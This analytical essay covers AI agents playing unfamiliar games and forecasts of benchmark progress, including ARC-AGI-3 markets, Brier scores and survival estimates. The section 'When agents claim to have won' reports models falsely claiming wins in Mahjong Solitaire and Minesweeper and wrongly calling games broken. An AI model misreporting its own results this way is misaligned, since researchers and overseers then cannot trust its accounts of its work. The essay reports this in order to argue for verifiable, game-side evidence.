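The games weren't strictly new to the models, since the framework had been public for years and many of its games imitate famous ones. Most of the models still rarely won, even though they had read the rules and had probably read about similar games.

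### The New York University argument

Julian Togelius, a co-author of GVGAI-LLM, and his colleagues made the broader case in 2026. According to NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game*, they argue that each of the main methods fails on new games for its own reason:

- Reinforcement learning produces experts in the exact game they trained on. Moving objects on the screen or changing their colours can be enough to make a trained agent useless.
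- Planning works on games it has never seen, but it needs a fast and accurate simulator.
- Language models learned from text, not from sequences of game states and actions. When they do succeed, it is often because someone has built elaborate software for that particular game.

Togelius and colleagues propose as a standard that an AI system should learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without having seen the game before and without enormous amounts of simulated play. They think current systems are far from meeting this standard. They treat programming as an exception, because it resembles a game with clear rules and quick feedback, and developers have trained their models on it extensively.

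The point about reinforcement learning fits the Atari record well, but the point about language models fits newer results less well. GPT-6 Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3 without instructions, and in one test it built its own simulator while playing. A model that can do this no longer needs the game to supply a simulator, at least when the rules are simple.

Later results also suggest that some failures had more to do with speed than with understanding. Slides for *Lmgame Bench*, a set of well-known games for language models, list slow responses, weak image understanding and repeated mistakes as reasons that models play badly without a harness. *AutoPILOT* (2026) measured the effect of speed on 170 short tasks in 34 browser games. When the game paused while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was thinking, the model completed 84.1% of the tasks with an existing harness, VISTA. In real time it completed 42.9%.

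The AutoPILOT harness lets the model write small control programs during play, so one decision can start a whole plan. With it, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 80.0% of the tasks in real time, and Claude Opus 5.5 rose from 41.2% to 67.6%. The harness was not written for these particular games, which weakens the claim that success depends on game-specific software. But the models may already have known many of the games, and the tasks were too short to test learning over tens of hours, so that part of the argument still stands.

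### Lumine 2

Lumine 2 is the most ambitious attempt so far to build one agent for full-length commercial games. It trained on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games (Zou 2026, *Lumine 2*). It watches the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse in real time, so it has no library like Mineflayer to locate objects, and the game doesn't pause while it decides what to do.

Lumine 2 receives five screenshots a second and chooses its next inputs every 200 milliseconds, according to Faisal (2026) in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*. It keeps the last 24 seconds of screenshots and a record of its reasoning from the last several minutes. A team led by Weihao Tan of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore built the agent on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

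The results differ in how much of each game was new.

| Game | In the gameplay training data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberpunk 2077 | Yes | Finished the main story in 23.7 hours |
| Marvel's Spider-Man 2 | Yes | Finished the main story in about 23 hours |
| Genshin Impact | Yes | Finished the Mondstadt story in 14.3 hours |
| Cyberpunk 2077: Phantom Liberty | No, but the main game was | Finished the expansion's main story |
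| Honkai: Star Rail, Phantom Blade Zero | No | Hours of "meaningful progress" |

Lumine 2's completion of Cyberpunk 2077 is impressive, but it isn't a first-contact result. Lumine 2 finished faster than the average player, who takes about 27.3 hours according to figures Faisal cites. That doesn't necessarily mean it plays better, because an agent that follows the main story without stopping can save hours that people spend exploring.

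Phantom Liberty is a better test of new material. The agent had never seen its missions, but it had already learned the controls, the combat and the general look of the game. A person who had just finished Cyberpunk 2077 would have the same advantages.

Honkai: Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero are separate games, so they come closest to a first encounter. "Unseen" here means that the agent did not train on recordings of the game. The underlying Qwen model's training data almost certainly included text about Honkai: Star Rail, which came out in 2023. The developers could also prepare the agent by training it on similar games.

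The measure of success for the unseen games is also much weaker than finishing a story, because "hours of meaningful progress" could describe the first tenth of a game or most of it. Faisal reports that the team tested 35 games, 14 of them unseen, and that the agent made hours of progress in every one. He also notes that the published material gives no success rates for individual games and no count of retries, and that nobody outside the team has reproduced the results. An agent that plays for hours will usually make some progress, so the unseen games can't yet provide a figure for a base rate.

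According to HeadTopics' *『サイバーパンク2077』を“24時間以内”にクリアする汎用ゲームAIが現れる。でも性能は作品によりけり、結構ドジな一面も*, a summary of a Japanese news report, the team measured five separate skills more precisely: close combat, shooting, menus, navigation and driving. The initial training on gameplay improved all five. Further training improved most of them but lowered the score for shooting. If skills can get worse even on the games used for these tests, performance on a new game probably depends a great deal on which skills it requires.

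### Earlier tests of transfer

The first version of the agent gives clearer evidence about new games, because its successes have definite endpoints. *Lumine* (2025) describes an agent that trained on Genshin Impact, a fantasy adventure in a large open world. The tests moved gradually further from that training:

- The agent finished two acts of the story that the last stage of training had left out, although the earlier stages had included them.
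- It travelled to a region that it had never seen in training and finished a mission that takes about an hour.
- It finished a 100-minute mission in Wuthering Waves, a different game, without further training.
- It finished the first chapter of Honkai: Star Rail, which takes about five hours, also without further training.

The first of these tests would count as unseen only under a loose definition. In the last two, the games were close to truly new to the agent, and the results show that its skills did not depend on one game's maps or missions. But Wuthering Waves plays much like Genshin Impact, and the company behind Genshin Impact also made Honkai: Star Rail. Fights in Honkai: Star Rail are turn-based, unlike those in Genshin Impact, so the agent had to handle at least one new system, though it comes with on-screen explanations.

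DeepMind has pursued a similar goal with SIMA, an agent that follows spoken or written instructions in 3D games. The first version learned more than 600 skills, such as climbing a ladder or opening a map. In November 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced SIMA 2, which is built around a Gemini model and can also reason about goals and talk to the player. Like Lumine 2, SIMA 2 sees only the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse.

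In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) credited SIMA 2 with "human-like play" in research environments and in games including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Hydroneer. The description gives no success rate and doesn't separate games used in training from held-out ones, so it can't be used as a first-contact score. Following an instruction such as "climb the ladder" is also much easier than working out what to do. A high success rate on instructions in a new game would show that the agent recognises the game's objects and controls, but not that it could win.

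Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, trained a game-playing network on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games. They then trained it further on each unseen game before testing it there. They report success rates up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than those of networks without the video training. An increase of 52% would raise a success rate of 20% to about 30%. *NitroGen* therefore shows that experience with other games helps an agent learn a new one, which is relevant to how long an agent takes to solve a new game. It provides little evidence of how well an agent plays a game it has never met.

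### When agents claim to have won

Tests on unfamiliar games often lack a ready-made scoring script, and an experiment by AI Village, a project that lets AI agents work together in public, shows why asking the agent how it did is not an adequate substitute. AI Village's *Claude Plays... Whatever it Wants* describes a contest among seven agents built on 2025 models. Each agent had a Linux computer and access to a group chat. The agents could choose any games and were told to complete as many as possible in a week, working three hours a day for five days.

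None of the models won a game, but two reported that they had. Claude Opus 4.1 reported a win in Mahjong Solitaire, a game of removing matching pairs of tiles, without having matched a single pair. Claude Opus 4 reported a win in Minesweeper, a game of working out where mines are hidden. It stated that it had flagged all ten mines and that the game's counter showed zero, when it had flagged only four and the counter showed six.

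A researcher who relied on these reports would have counted two wins instead of none. AI Village's impression is that agents mistakenly report success much more often than failure, so self-reports will tend to make AI systems look better than they are, even over many games. It isn't clear whether the two models misread the screen or misrepresented what they saw, but the count would be wrong either way.

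Gemini 2.5 Pro made a different kind of false report. It tried more than 19 games and abandoned most of them as broken after it missed a button or dragged the wrong object. If the organisers had removed the games that Gemini reported as faulty, they would have discarded its failures and raised its apparent success rate.

Reliable evidence comes from the game itself, such as a final score, a saved state or a server log like the one for the NetHack win. A recording also works if someone other than the player checks it. Such evidence also matters for the games Lumine 2 had not seen, because someone has to decide which hours of play count as progress.

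The contest is weaker evidence about unfamiliar games, since Minesweeper, chess and Sudoku are among the best-known games in the world. The agents mostly failed because they misread the screen or acted too slowly. Gemini lost at Tetris almost immediately because it could act only every few seconds. GPT-5 spent much of the week on Minesweeper without seeing the board accurately, and o3 spent nearly all of it looking for a spreadsheet that probably didn't exist. Newer models have improved at many of these skills, as the Pokémon and desktop results show, so the zero wins are no longer a good estimate of what agents can do.

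### Which kinds of novelty agents can handle

A new game can be new in several ways, and the results differ accordingly.

| What is new | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missions and places in a known game | Lumine 2 on Phantom Liberty | Finished the main story |
| A different game in a familiar genre | Lumine on Honkai: Star Rail | Finished a five-hour chapter |
| Short puzzle games with unexplained rules | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
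| A long game with unfamiliar, unexplained rules | None | Unknown |

New missions and places cause agents the least trouble. Most big commercial games teach their controls, display the current objective and mark the way to it, so an agent that can read the screen, move and fight can make progress without understanding much of the story. A publisher's next open-world adventure will probably resemble its last one in these ways. An agent like Lumine 2 could probably play such a game for hours on the day it comes out, though it might not finish it.

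Unfamiliar rules used to be a clear weakness of AI models, and they still are for many. GPT-6 Astra's scores show that the best models can now discover the rules of short games, though practice on similar puzzles may have helped. The scores don't establish that these models can handle new rules in general.

Long-term memory remains the least certain part. During its 23.7 hours in Cyberpunk 2077, Lumine 2 received about 427,000 screenshots but could look back at only the latest 120, plus its notes on the last few minutes. It could finish because the game keeps track of the current mission. If a game required a clue from ten hours earlier, the agent would have no record of it. Zou reports that the recurring failures point to memory and learning during play, and that low-level control is no longer the main obstacle.

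Togelius and colleagues' standard also requires learning during play. ARC-AGI-3 tests this over minutes, while Lumine 2's games last for hours but include instructions along the way. Forecasters have no direct result showing how a model would do in its first 30 hours with a long, strange game that has no instructions. Success on either easier task is weak evidence about such a game, because a rule learned in the first hour is useful in the thirtieth only if the agent still remembers it.

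## What forecasters said near release, and what happened

A forecast about a kind of game that nobody has tested yet must rest partly on judgement, and earlier forecasts give some idea of how good that judgement is. The most precise earlier forecasts come from 2026 and concern the ARC-AGI tests. Users of Manifold, a website where people bet play money on questions they write, opened several markets on these tests. A market at 52% means that the traders together gave the event roughly a 52% chance.

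### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 70% chance that a model would finish a game by June scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it does and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't.

Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a higher average did worse than someone who always gave that answer. Grugett, who works on Manifold, quotes averages of 0.168 for Manifold and 0.111 for Metaculus, another forecasting site, and concedes that Metaculus does better. But the two sites have different questions, and easy questions produce low scores, so the gap doesn't measure skill alone.

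The Brier score requires a probability and a deadline, and the older forecasts about games often had neither. In 2012 Bellemare and colleagues thought that competence across the whole range of Atari games was attainable soon. Competence at the last games took until 2020, which most people wouldn't call soon. In 2020 Küttler and colleagues thought that winning ten NetHack games in a row was out of reach for the foreseeable future, and six years later no system has done it.

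### ARC-AGI-2 and the last few points

Traders were too optimistic about ARC-AGI-2, the test with static puzzles. Manifold's market *Will any AI model score above 90% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* had a deadline of April 2026. In mid-February, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think raised the best score from 54% to 84.6%, and soon afterwards traders put the chance of a score above 90% by the deadline at 57%. One trader closed only part of a bet against this outcome, arguing that the remaining puzzles were the ones designed to be hardest for AI systems.

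By 24 March, Manifold traders had lowered the price to 18%. After ARC-AGI-3 came out on 25 March, Push to Talk reported that no model had yet reached 90% on the older test. With at most a week left, the answer was almost certainly no, which gives the February price a Brier score of 0.32 and the March price 0.03. Claude Opus 5 had a score of 90.4% by late July, so the February traders were not far off in their timing.

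A 30-point jump probably made the last five points look easy. The traders also had to guess what would count as a model. On 24 February the market's creator ruled out agents, but said a model running in Claude Code, an agent program, would qualify. The next day the creator allowed general-purpose harnesses but excluded those built for ARC-AGI.

An earlier, similar question about the same test had a very different outcome. Manifold's *ARC-AGI-2 prize winning score >=50% in 2025?* resolved to no in December 2025 because the contest winner scored 24%. Commercial models passed 50% at around that time, but they weren't eligible for the prize.

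### When a model would reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3

The Manifold market *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* counts only scores on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard. On 17 June 2026, the highest verified score was 1.5%. GPT-6 Astra passed 50% on 3 September, scoring 62.7% in the standard harness.

| 50% before | Price on 17 June | What happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2026 | 15% | No | 0.02 |
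| 1 January 2027 | 52% | Yes | 0.23 |
| 1 July 2027 | 81% | Yes | 0.04 |
| 1 January 2028 | 87% | Yes | 0.02 |
| 1 July 2028 | 88% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 1 January 2029 | 91% | Yes | 0.01 |

The excellent average, about 0.05, is weak evidence of forecasting skill. GPT-6 Astra's score settled five of the six rows at once, and four of those had deadlines so distant that a high price was easy to get right. The 52% forecast was only slightly better than a 50% guess.

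If the traders' probability was spread evenly between July and January, the prices also imply an even chance that a model would pass 50% by about 22 December, 188 days after the prices in the table. A model passed 50% after only 78 days, on 3 September. This was earlier than the traders expected but not a great surprise, because the same prices imply a chance of about 28% that it would happen by then.

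They were also less wrong than the trend. Scores that can't exceed 100% often follow an S-shaped curve, on which the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise by the same amount every month. The best score was 0.5% on 25 March and 1.5% on 1 June, so the log-odds rose from −5.29 to −4.18 in 68 days. A score of 50% has log-odds of zero. At the same pace, a model would have needed another

4.18 / 1.11 × 68 ≈ 256 days,

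which leads to the middle of February 2027. The traders expected progress to speed up, and it sped up more than they expected. Two scores are very little to base a curve on, though, and ARC-AGI-3's formula gives so little weight to early levels that a curve fitted to low scores is especially unreliable.

### What "human baseline" meant

Manifold's market *Above human scores on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026?* stood at 16% on 1 May. One trader put the chance below 1%. The market resolves to yes if any model matches or beats the human baseline during the year, as judged by the test's makers. Whether GPT-6 Astra's results of 3 September meet that condition depends on which human baseline is used.

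| Meaning of the human baseline | GPT-6 Astra | Answer on 3 September | Brier score of the 16% price |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average tester's score, which OpenAI puts at 48% | 62.7% or 99.9% | Yes | 0.71 |
| The median player's number of actions per level | Fewer actions on 96% of levels | Yes | 0.71 |
| A score of 100% | 62.7% or 99.9% | No | 0.03 |

The first reading is the natural meaning of "above human scores", but it relies on OpenAI's estimate, and under the question's terms the benchmark's makers do the evaluation. A trader could support the second by citing ARC Prize's announcement that the model "surpasses the human baseline in action efficiency". Traders who favoured the third pointed out that ARC Prize's technical report defines the baseline as 100%. On that reading, the best result fell short by a tenth of a point. If ARC Prize's own evaluation confirms the 100% that TecStudio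 reported for GPT-6.2 Astra in November, the answer will be yes on all three readings.

Traders had argued about this since the spring. One of them played a public game and used 469 actions in total, against 577 for the baseline, but scored 76.6% because, under the rules at the time, using fewer actions than the baseline on one level could not make up for using more on another.

The April rule change then raised the maximum for a single level to 115%, and one trader concluded that a model could now score 115% overall. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that the total is capped at 100%. With maximum effort and OpenAI's memory features, the model used about half as many actions per level as the baseline but scored 98.6%. Without a cap, it would almost certainly have scored over 100%. If ARC Prize does cap the total at 100%, no model can score above the baseline, and matching it requires a perfect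 result.

### How the April rule change affected the bets

When the scoring rules changed, people had already bet on the 50% market under the old rules, which compared a system with the second-best player on each level instead of the median player. The market's creator would have preferred to keep the old rules, but ARC Prize doesn't publish the private results needed to recalculate a score, so the market switched to the more generous rules.

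ARC Prize put the effect of the rule change at about half a percentage point, but it could be much larger for a system that finishes many levels. Suppose the second-best player needs 20 actions for a level, and the median player and the system each need 30. The system scores (20/30)² = 44% for that level under the old rules and 100% under the new ones. A system that doesn't finish the level gets nothing under either. So GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% might have been much lower under the old rules, possibly below 50%.

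The published scores from March also changed. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led at launch with 0.37%, ahead of GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. In ARC Prize's later figures, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50% and GPT-5.4 had fallen to 0.20%. More generous rules can't lower a score, so ARC Prize probably changed something else too, perhaps by running the models again. A bet on which company led at release would have resolved differently a few weeks later.

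Scores can change within days. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ARC Prize revised five metrics after GPT-6 Astra's launch. A forecasting question that depends on a published score should say which day's score counts.

### Which harness counted

Harnesses caused a separate dispute in Manifold's market *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*. On 1 May, traders gave OpenAI 32%, Anthropic 26%, Google 23% and everyone else 18%. OpenAI won, so its 32% price has a Brier score of 0.46, slightly better than the 0.56 from giving each option 25%.

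In April the market's creator had linked to a fairly simple harness with which Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 80% on the public games. If results on public games with any harness had counted, the question would have resolved before most people bet. The creator worried that counting them would turn the market into a race to submit a harness, and leaned towards accepting only language models without one. One trader objected that nobody could define a harness objectively. Another suggested using ARC Prize's leaderboard to decide.

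That suggestion was sensible when each model had one official score, but since September ARC Prize has listed two for some models. This didn't affect either market about 50%, because GPT-6 Astra is an OpenAI model and both its scores were above 50%. The answer to a question that asked for 90% by the end of September would have depended on the harness.

The rule that ARC Prize described in the spring arguably favours the higher score. Its president, Greg Kamradt, told Push to Talk that the dividing line was the API, the interface through which companies sell access to their models. Advice that a tester adds in front of the API doesn't count as the model's own ability, but features behind it count if they are publicly available and not aimed at the test. OpenAI's two memory features seem to meet those conditions. But for OpenAI's models, a trader who looked at the leaderboard in June would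 have seen only scores that excluded those features.

### Few traders and play money

Small groups of traders set all these prices. The market on when a model would reach 50% had 26 traders and a total volume of about 1,500 mana, Manifold's play currency. New users start with 1,000 mana, so one newcomer could have moved the price substantially. On 11 June, Accrue's *Manifold Creator* listed 24 traders in the market on the first laboratory, only two more than on 1 May. The market on the human baseline had 75.

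Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) says that markets become more accurate as more people bet, both in theory and in practice. It contrasts the small internal markets that companies and governments have tried with Polymarket and Kalshi, where people now trade billions of dollars a month. A price set by 26 people with play money is closer to the opinion of a small group of interested people. It is still useful, because these traders followed the test closely and knew its rules better than most commentators.

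### Predictions from March to July

The most confident prediction came from Lukas Donkers, one of the people who made the games. Before any model had reached 1%, he told Push to Talk that he was "quite bearish" about AI systems solving ARC-AGI-3, stressing that this was his personal view. He believed only a completely new kind of system could do it, probably one not based on transformers, the network design behind today's language models. He thought an unknown developer might succeed, but that a big laboratory couldn't get there by using more money and computing power.

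Within about half a year, a big laboratory's commercial model scored 99.9%. Donkers could reply that the model reached only 62.7% with the standard harness, or that OpenAI may have changed more than the size of its models. His claim about big laboratories was still wrong, and he gave no date or probability that would limit the error.

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more actions than people even after they learned to win. A trader in the human-baseline market similarly predicted that by the end of the year models would finish nearly all the games, but that inefficiency would keep their scores between 4% and 25%. Claude Opus 5 had scored above that range by 24 July.

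Forecasters in July could use a much steeper trend. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto noted that GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and that its successor, about three months later, scored 7.8%. Alberto wrote that extending the line "the way the AI guys like to do" would mean a solved test by the end of the year. An S-shaped curve through those two scores gives about the same result, reaching 50% around the end of September and 90% in December. GPT-6 Astra passed both marks on 3 September with OpenAI's memory features, so even this forecast was a little slow. With the standard harness, it passed only the 50% mark.

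Alberto also argued that reaching 50% by then depended on a better harness rather than a smarter model. OpenAI's experiment later that month is evidence against this, because better memory settings raised the same model's score only to 38.3%, even on the easier public games. The first model to pass 50% on the semi-private games used the ordinary harness.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* revisits a forecast, made a month earlier, of METR's 50% time horizon on software tasks at the end of 2026. The longest measured horizon at the time of the forecast was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and the forecaster raised this to 24 in case progress had sped up. A month later, the forecaster considered 24 hours too low. But METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June was only 11.3 hours, with a range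 from 5 to 40, so the measurements available by then did not clearly show whether the forecast was too low.

### Whether the errors lean one way

Most of the 2026 forecasts that missed predicted slower progress than occurred. Donkers, ARC Prize, the trader who expected at most 25% and the traders who gave 52% all made this error on ARC-AGI-3, as did the traders at 16% on two of the three readings. If five unrelated forecasts were each equally likely to err in either direction, all five would be too slow only about 3% of the time.

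However, these five forecasts are related, so they provide little more evidence about forecasters in general than one or two would. GPT-6 Astra alone proved four of them wrong, and Opus 5 had exceeded the fifth only six weeks earlier. If OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra four months later and no competitor had passed 50% in the meantime, the 52% forecast would have looked slightly too fast, and the 16% forecast would have looked fine.

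People also publish and remember some forecasts more than others. Someone surprised by a new model has more reason to write about it than someone whose guess was about right. The makers of a test have their own reasons to expect it to last.

The forecast that was most clearly too fast, the 57% for ARC-AGI-2, concerned the last few points of a test on which models already scored 84.6%. The forecasts that were too slow mostly concerned a test on which models still scored close to zero. Forecasters may tend to underestimate how fast scores rise from zero and overestimate how fast they gain the last few points. Bellemare and colleagues' optimism also fits this pattern, since AI systems solved typical Atari games fairly quickly but took years to solve the hardest few. The pattern is plausible, but it comes from three tests and was easy to find after the fact.

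Even if the questions were independent, a handful would not be enough to show that the forecasts were biased. If five independent events each have a 50% chance, four or more of them will happen 19% of the time. Distinguishing bias from luck would take dozens of forecasts about unrelated environments, made before the results, with the harness, the version and the definition of "human" fixed in advance.

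## Counting the cases: how long environments lasted

A forecaster can also start from how long earlier environments took to solve, rather than from opinions. The result depends on which environments the forecaster counts, so they should set the rule for including environments before looking at the times.

### The rule and the cases

An environment enters the count if it meets four conditions:

- It is interactive, which leaves out static puzzles such as ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.
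- Somebody presented it as a test for AI systems in a known month.
- It has a definite threshold, which is the game's ending if it has one, otherwise the human baseline, and otherwise 80% of the maximum score.
- Published results show roughly when a system first passed the threshold, or give no sign that any has.

The 80% threshold applies to ARC-AGI-3 because people disagree about its human baseline. A corrected version of a test keeps the original release date, while a set of new tasks counts as a new case. Any system that succeeded after the release counts, whatever help it had.

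The unsolved environments include Craftax, EdgeBench and EBR-bench. Craftax is a 2024 game of crafting and dungeon exploration, built for training agents quickly. In *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax*, Cornelisse (2026) trained a small network from scratch for 20 billion steps and reached 71% of the maximum reward. ByteDance's *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 long tasks, from software engineering to games, on which an agent works for at least 12 hours with regular feedback. EBR-bench uses a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, to test whether systems learn from experience. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced it in July as a game that AI can't master.

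The table counts whole months up to the end of November 2026.

| Environment | Released | Threshold | First system past it, or best score | Months | Help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokémon Red/Blue | February 2025 | Finish the game | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | Screen contents as text, route helpers |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 80% | GPT-6 Astra | 5 | OpenAI's memory features |
| SWE-bench Pro | September 2025 | 80% | Claude Fable 5 | 8 | Developer's own harness |
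| OSWorld | April 2024 | Students' 72.36% | Agent S3 | 20 | Code, ten attempts per task |
| SWE-bench | October 2023 | 80% | Best reported model | At most 28 | Corrected subset of tasks |
| NetHack | June 2020 | One win | GPT-6 Astra | 75 | Self-written harness, source code |
| Minecraft | Mid-2019 | Ender Dragon | Claude Opus 5 agent | At most 88 | 37 ready-made tools |
| Atari, 57 games | July 2012 | Human baseline on every game | Agent57 | 92 | Up to 41 years of practice per game |
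| Craftax | February 2024 | 80% of maximum reward | Unsolved, 71% | Over 33 | Trained on the game |
| GVGAI-LLM | August 2025 | 80% of games won | Unsolved, 54% on six games | Over 15 | Perfect simulator |
| OSWorld 2.0 | June 2026 | 80% full completion | Unsolved, 32.0% | Over 5 | 500 steps |
| EdgeBench | July 2026 | 80 out of 100 | Unsolved, 51.3 | Over 4 | 12 hours per task |
| EBR-bench | July 2026 | Top human score | Unsolved at launch | Over 4 | Repeated attempts |

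The OSWorld 2.0 score is from Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, and Steel.dev names it as the best result for full completion. Steel.dev excludes Anthropic's 41.7% because Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading.

Thirteen hand-picked cases are a very small sample, and the rule leaves out some environments that systems have probably solved. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes AndroidWorld, a test of phone use, as saturated for specialised agents on simple tasks, but gives no date. WebArena and Terminal-Bench also lack a usable date. GPT-6 Astra finished the puzzle game Portal in 24 hours for $571 in tokens, according to Tom's Hardware, but nobody had set Portal as a test beforehand, so it has no start date.

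Some games have no threshold for being solved. In Agent Island, language models try to persuade each other and vote each other out until one remains. As Murphy points out in *Agent Island* (2026), a new model can always beat the current leader, so nobody can say when the game is solved.

### The Kaplan–Meier curve

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates S(t), the chance that an environment is still unsolved t months after its release. It uses every case for as long as somebody could observe it. At each month in which a system solved an environment, the forecaster counts the cases "at risk", meaning those that had lasted at least that long without a solution, and calculates

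S(t) = product of (1 − solved / at risk)

over all such months up to t.

| Month | At risk | Solved | Factor | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 0.923 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.831 |
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.727 |
| 20 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.606 |
| 28 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.485 |
| 75 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.323 |
| 88 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.162 |
| 92 | 1 | 1 | 0/1 | 0 |

All 13 cases were at risk in month 2, when Gemini finished Pokémon. Only ten were still at risk by month 5, because that case had been solved and EdgeBench and EBR-bench are only four months old. These two newer cases therefore affect only the factor for month 2, but every later value of S(t) includes that factor. Without them, the chance of a solution within a year would be about one percentage point higher.

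The chance that an environment is solved is 17% within six months, 27% (1 − 0.727) within a year, and 39% within two years. The curve reaches zero at month 92 only because a system solved the longest case, so it doesn't mean that every environment will be solved within eight years.

A standard 95% confidence interval for the one-year figure runs from about 10% to 64%, and even that range holds only if the cases are independent. The figure also depends on counting GVGAI-LLM, EdgeBench and EBR-bench as still unsolved, although a newer model might pass them if somebody tested it. Without those three, the one-year figure is 31%.

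### A constant hazard rate

A simpler method assumes that an unsolved environment has the same chance of being solved in every month of its life. The hazard rate is then the number of solved cases divided by the total time that all cases spent unsolved:

- The eight solved cases lasted 2 + 5 + 8 + 20 + 28 + 75 + 88 + 92 = 318 months.
- The five unsolved cases have lasted 33 + 15 + 5 + 4 + 4 = 61 months.
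- Together that is 379 months, or 31.6 environment-years.
- The rate is 8 / 31.6 = 0.253 per year.

The chance of a solution within t years is 1 − exp(−0.253 × t), which gives 12% for six months, 22% for one year and 40% for two.

The two methods differ by about five points in the first year because three environments were solved within eight months, more than a constant rate would predict. The constant-rate method smooths out such clusters and can be extended past the oldest case. Kaplan–Meier makes no assumption about the shape of the curve, but its estimate jumps whenever a single environment is solved.

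### Environments released since 2023

Atari, Minecraft and NetHack spent most of their time unsolved before strong language models existed. Leaving them out removes three solved cases and 255 of the 379 months. Ten cases remain, five of them solved, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate for one year becomes

S(12) = 9/10 × 6/7 × 4/5 = 0.617,

a 38% chance of a solution. The constant rate is 5 / 10.3 = 0.48 per year, which also gives 38%. For two years the methods give 59% and 62%.

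This close agreement says little about accuracy, because modest changes to the rule move the answer much further.

| Rule, for environments since 2023 | Kaplan–Meier, one year | Constant rate, one year |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 38% | 38% |
| Without Pokémon | 31% | 33% |
| OSWorld 2.0 solved at 70% partial credit | 47% | 45% |
| Less help allowed | 0% | 22% |

Anthropic publicised the Pokémon test only once it had a model that could win three badges, which is a good reason to drop the test from the count. If partial credit were used, OSWorld 2.0 would count as solved within three months of its release, because GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on that measure in September.

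In the last row, Pokémon must be solved without a map or ready-made helpers (13 months), OSWorld without code (24 months), ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness (unsolved when last tested, after 5 months) and SWE-bench Pro on Scale AI's harness (unsolved after 14 months). Under these conditions, no system solved any of the ten environments within the environment's first year. The 0% doesn't mean that solving one that quickly is impossible, since researchers have followed only six of the ten for a full year.

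A stricter threshold matters only if it moves a case past the forecast's deadline. Requiring ten NetHack wins in a row wouldn't change any one-year figure, because even a single win took six years. But whether the card game Slay the Spire 2, released in March 2026, counts as solved depends on the threshold. According to The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2*, leading models won no games in five tested setups. Researchers then built an agent that assembles a new, short, organised prompt for every decision. With a library of tactical rules, it won six of ten games at the lowest difficulty, where people win 16% of games.

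OpenAI had also reported a win in the game by July. A system therefore solved Slay the Spire 2 within about four months if one win counts as solving it, but the game is unsolved if the threshold is winning 80% of games at the hardest setting, since Chen puts the best models' win rate at 20% or less.

### Wider studies of benchmarks

Larger studies avoid the problem of 13 hand-picked cases, but they measure something other than time to solution. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 benchmarks for language models and found 29 saturated. By this they mean that the test no longer reliably separates the best models. They compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, and calculate

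R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, and saturation index = exp(−R²),

where SE is the estimated random error in the difference. An index of at least 0.7 counts as saturated.

The error estimate treats a test of n questions as if it had only √n, so that very large tests don't dominate. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions and the two scores are 90% and 88%. With an effective size of 100, SE is 4.4 points, R is 0.45 and the index is 0.82, so the test is saturated. With the full 10,000, SE is 0.44 points and the index is practically zero. Akhtar and colleagues report that switching between √n and n barely changes the ranking of benchmarks, but that only 18% of benchmarks stay in the same saturation band, out of five. The "nearly half" figure therefore depends heavily on which of the two is used.

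Saturated also doesn't mean solved, because the index uses the best score so far in place of a true maximum. Five models stuck at 20% would count as saturated.

Among benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that hiding the test data gives no lasting protection against saturation. Their sample had 56 public benchmarks but only four private ones, which is too few to show that privacy doesn't help, because reclassifying a single private benchmark would change that group's saturation rate by 25 percentage points.

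An 80% threshold comes closer to the usual meaning of solved. In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used, and found that models had passed 80% on 27 of them. The other 25 included 15 from 2025, eight from 2024 and two from before 2023. Even if all 27 solved benchmarks were from before 2025, ten of the 37 from that period, or 27%, were still unsolved. This doesn't quite support Deveci and Ataman's conclusion that models had passed nearly all of these older benchmarks. They don't report how long models took to pass 80% on each benchmark, so a forecaster can't calculate a waiting time from the totals.

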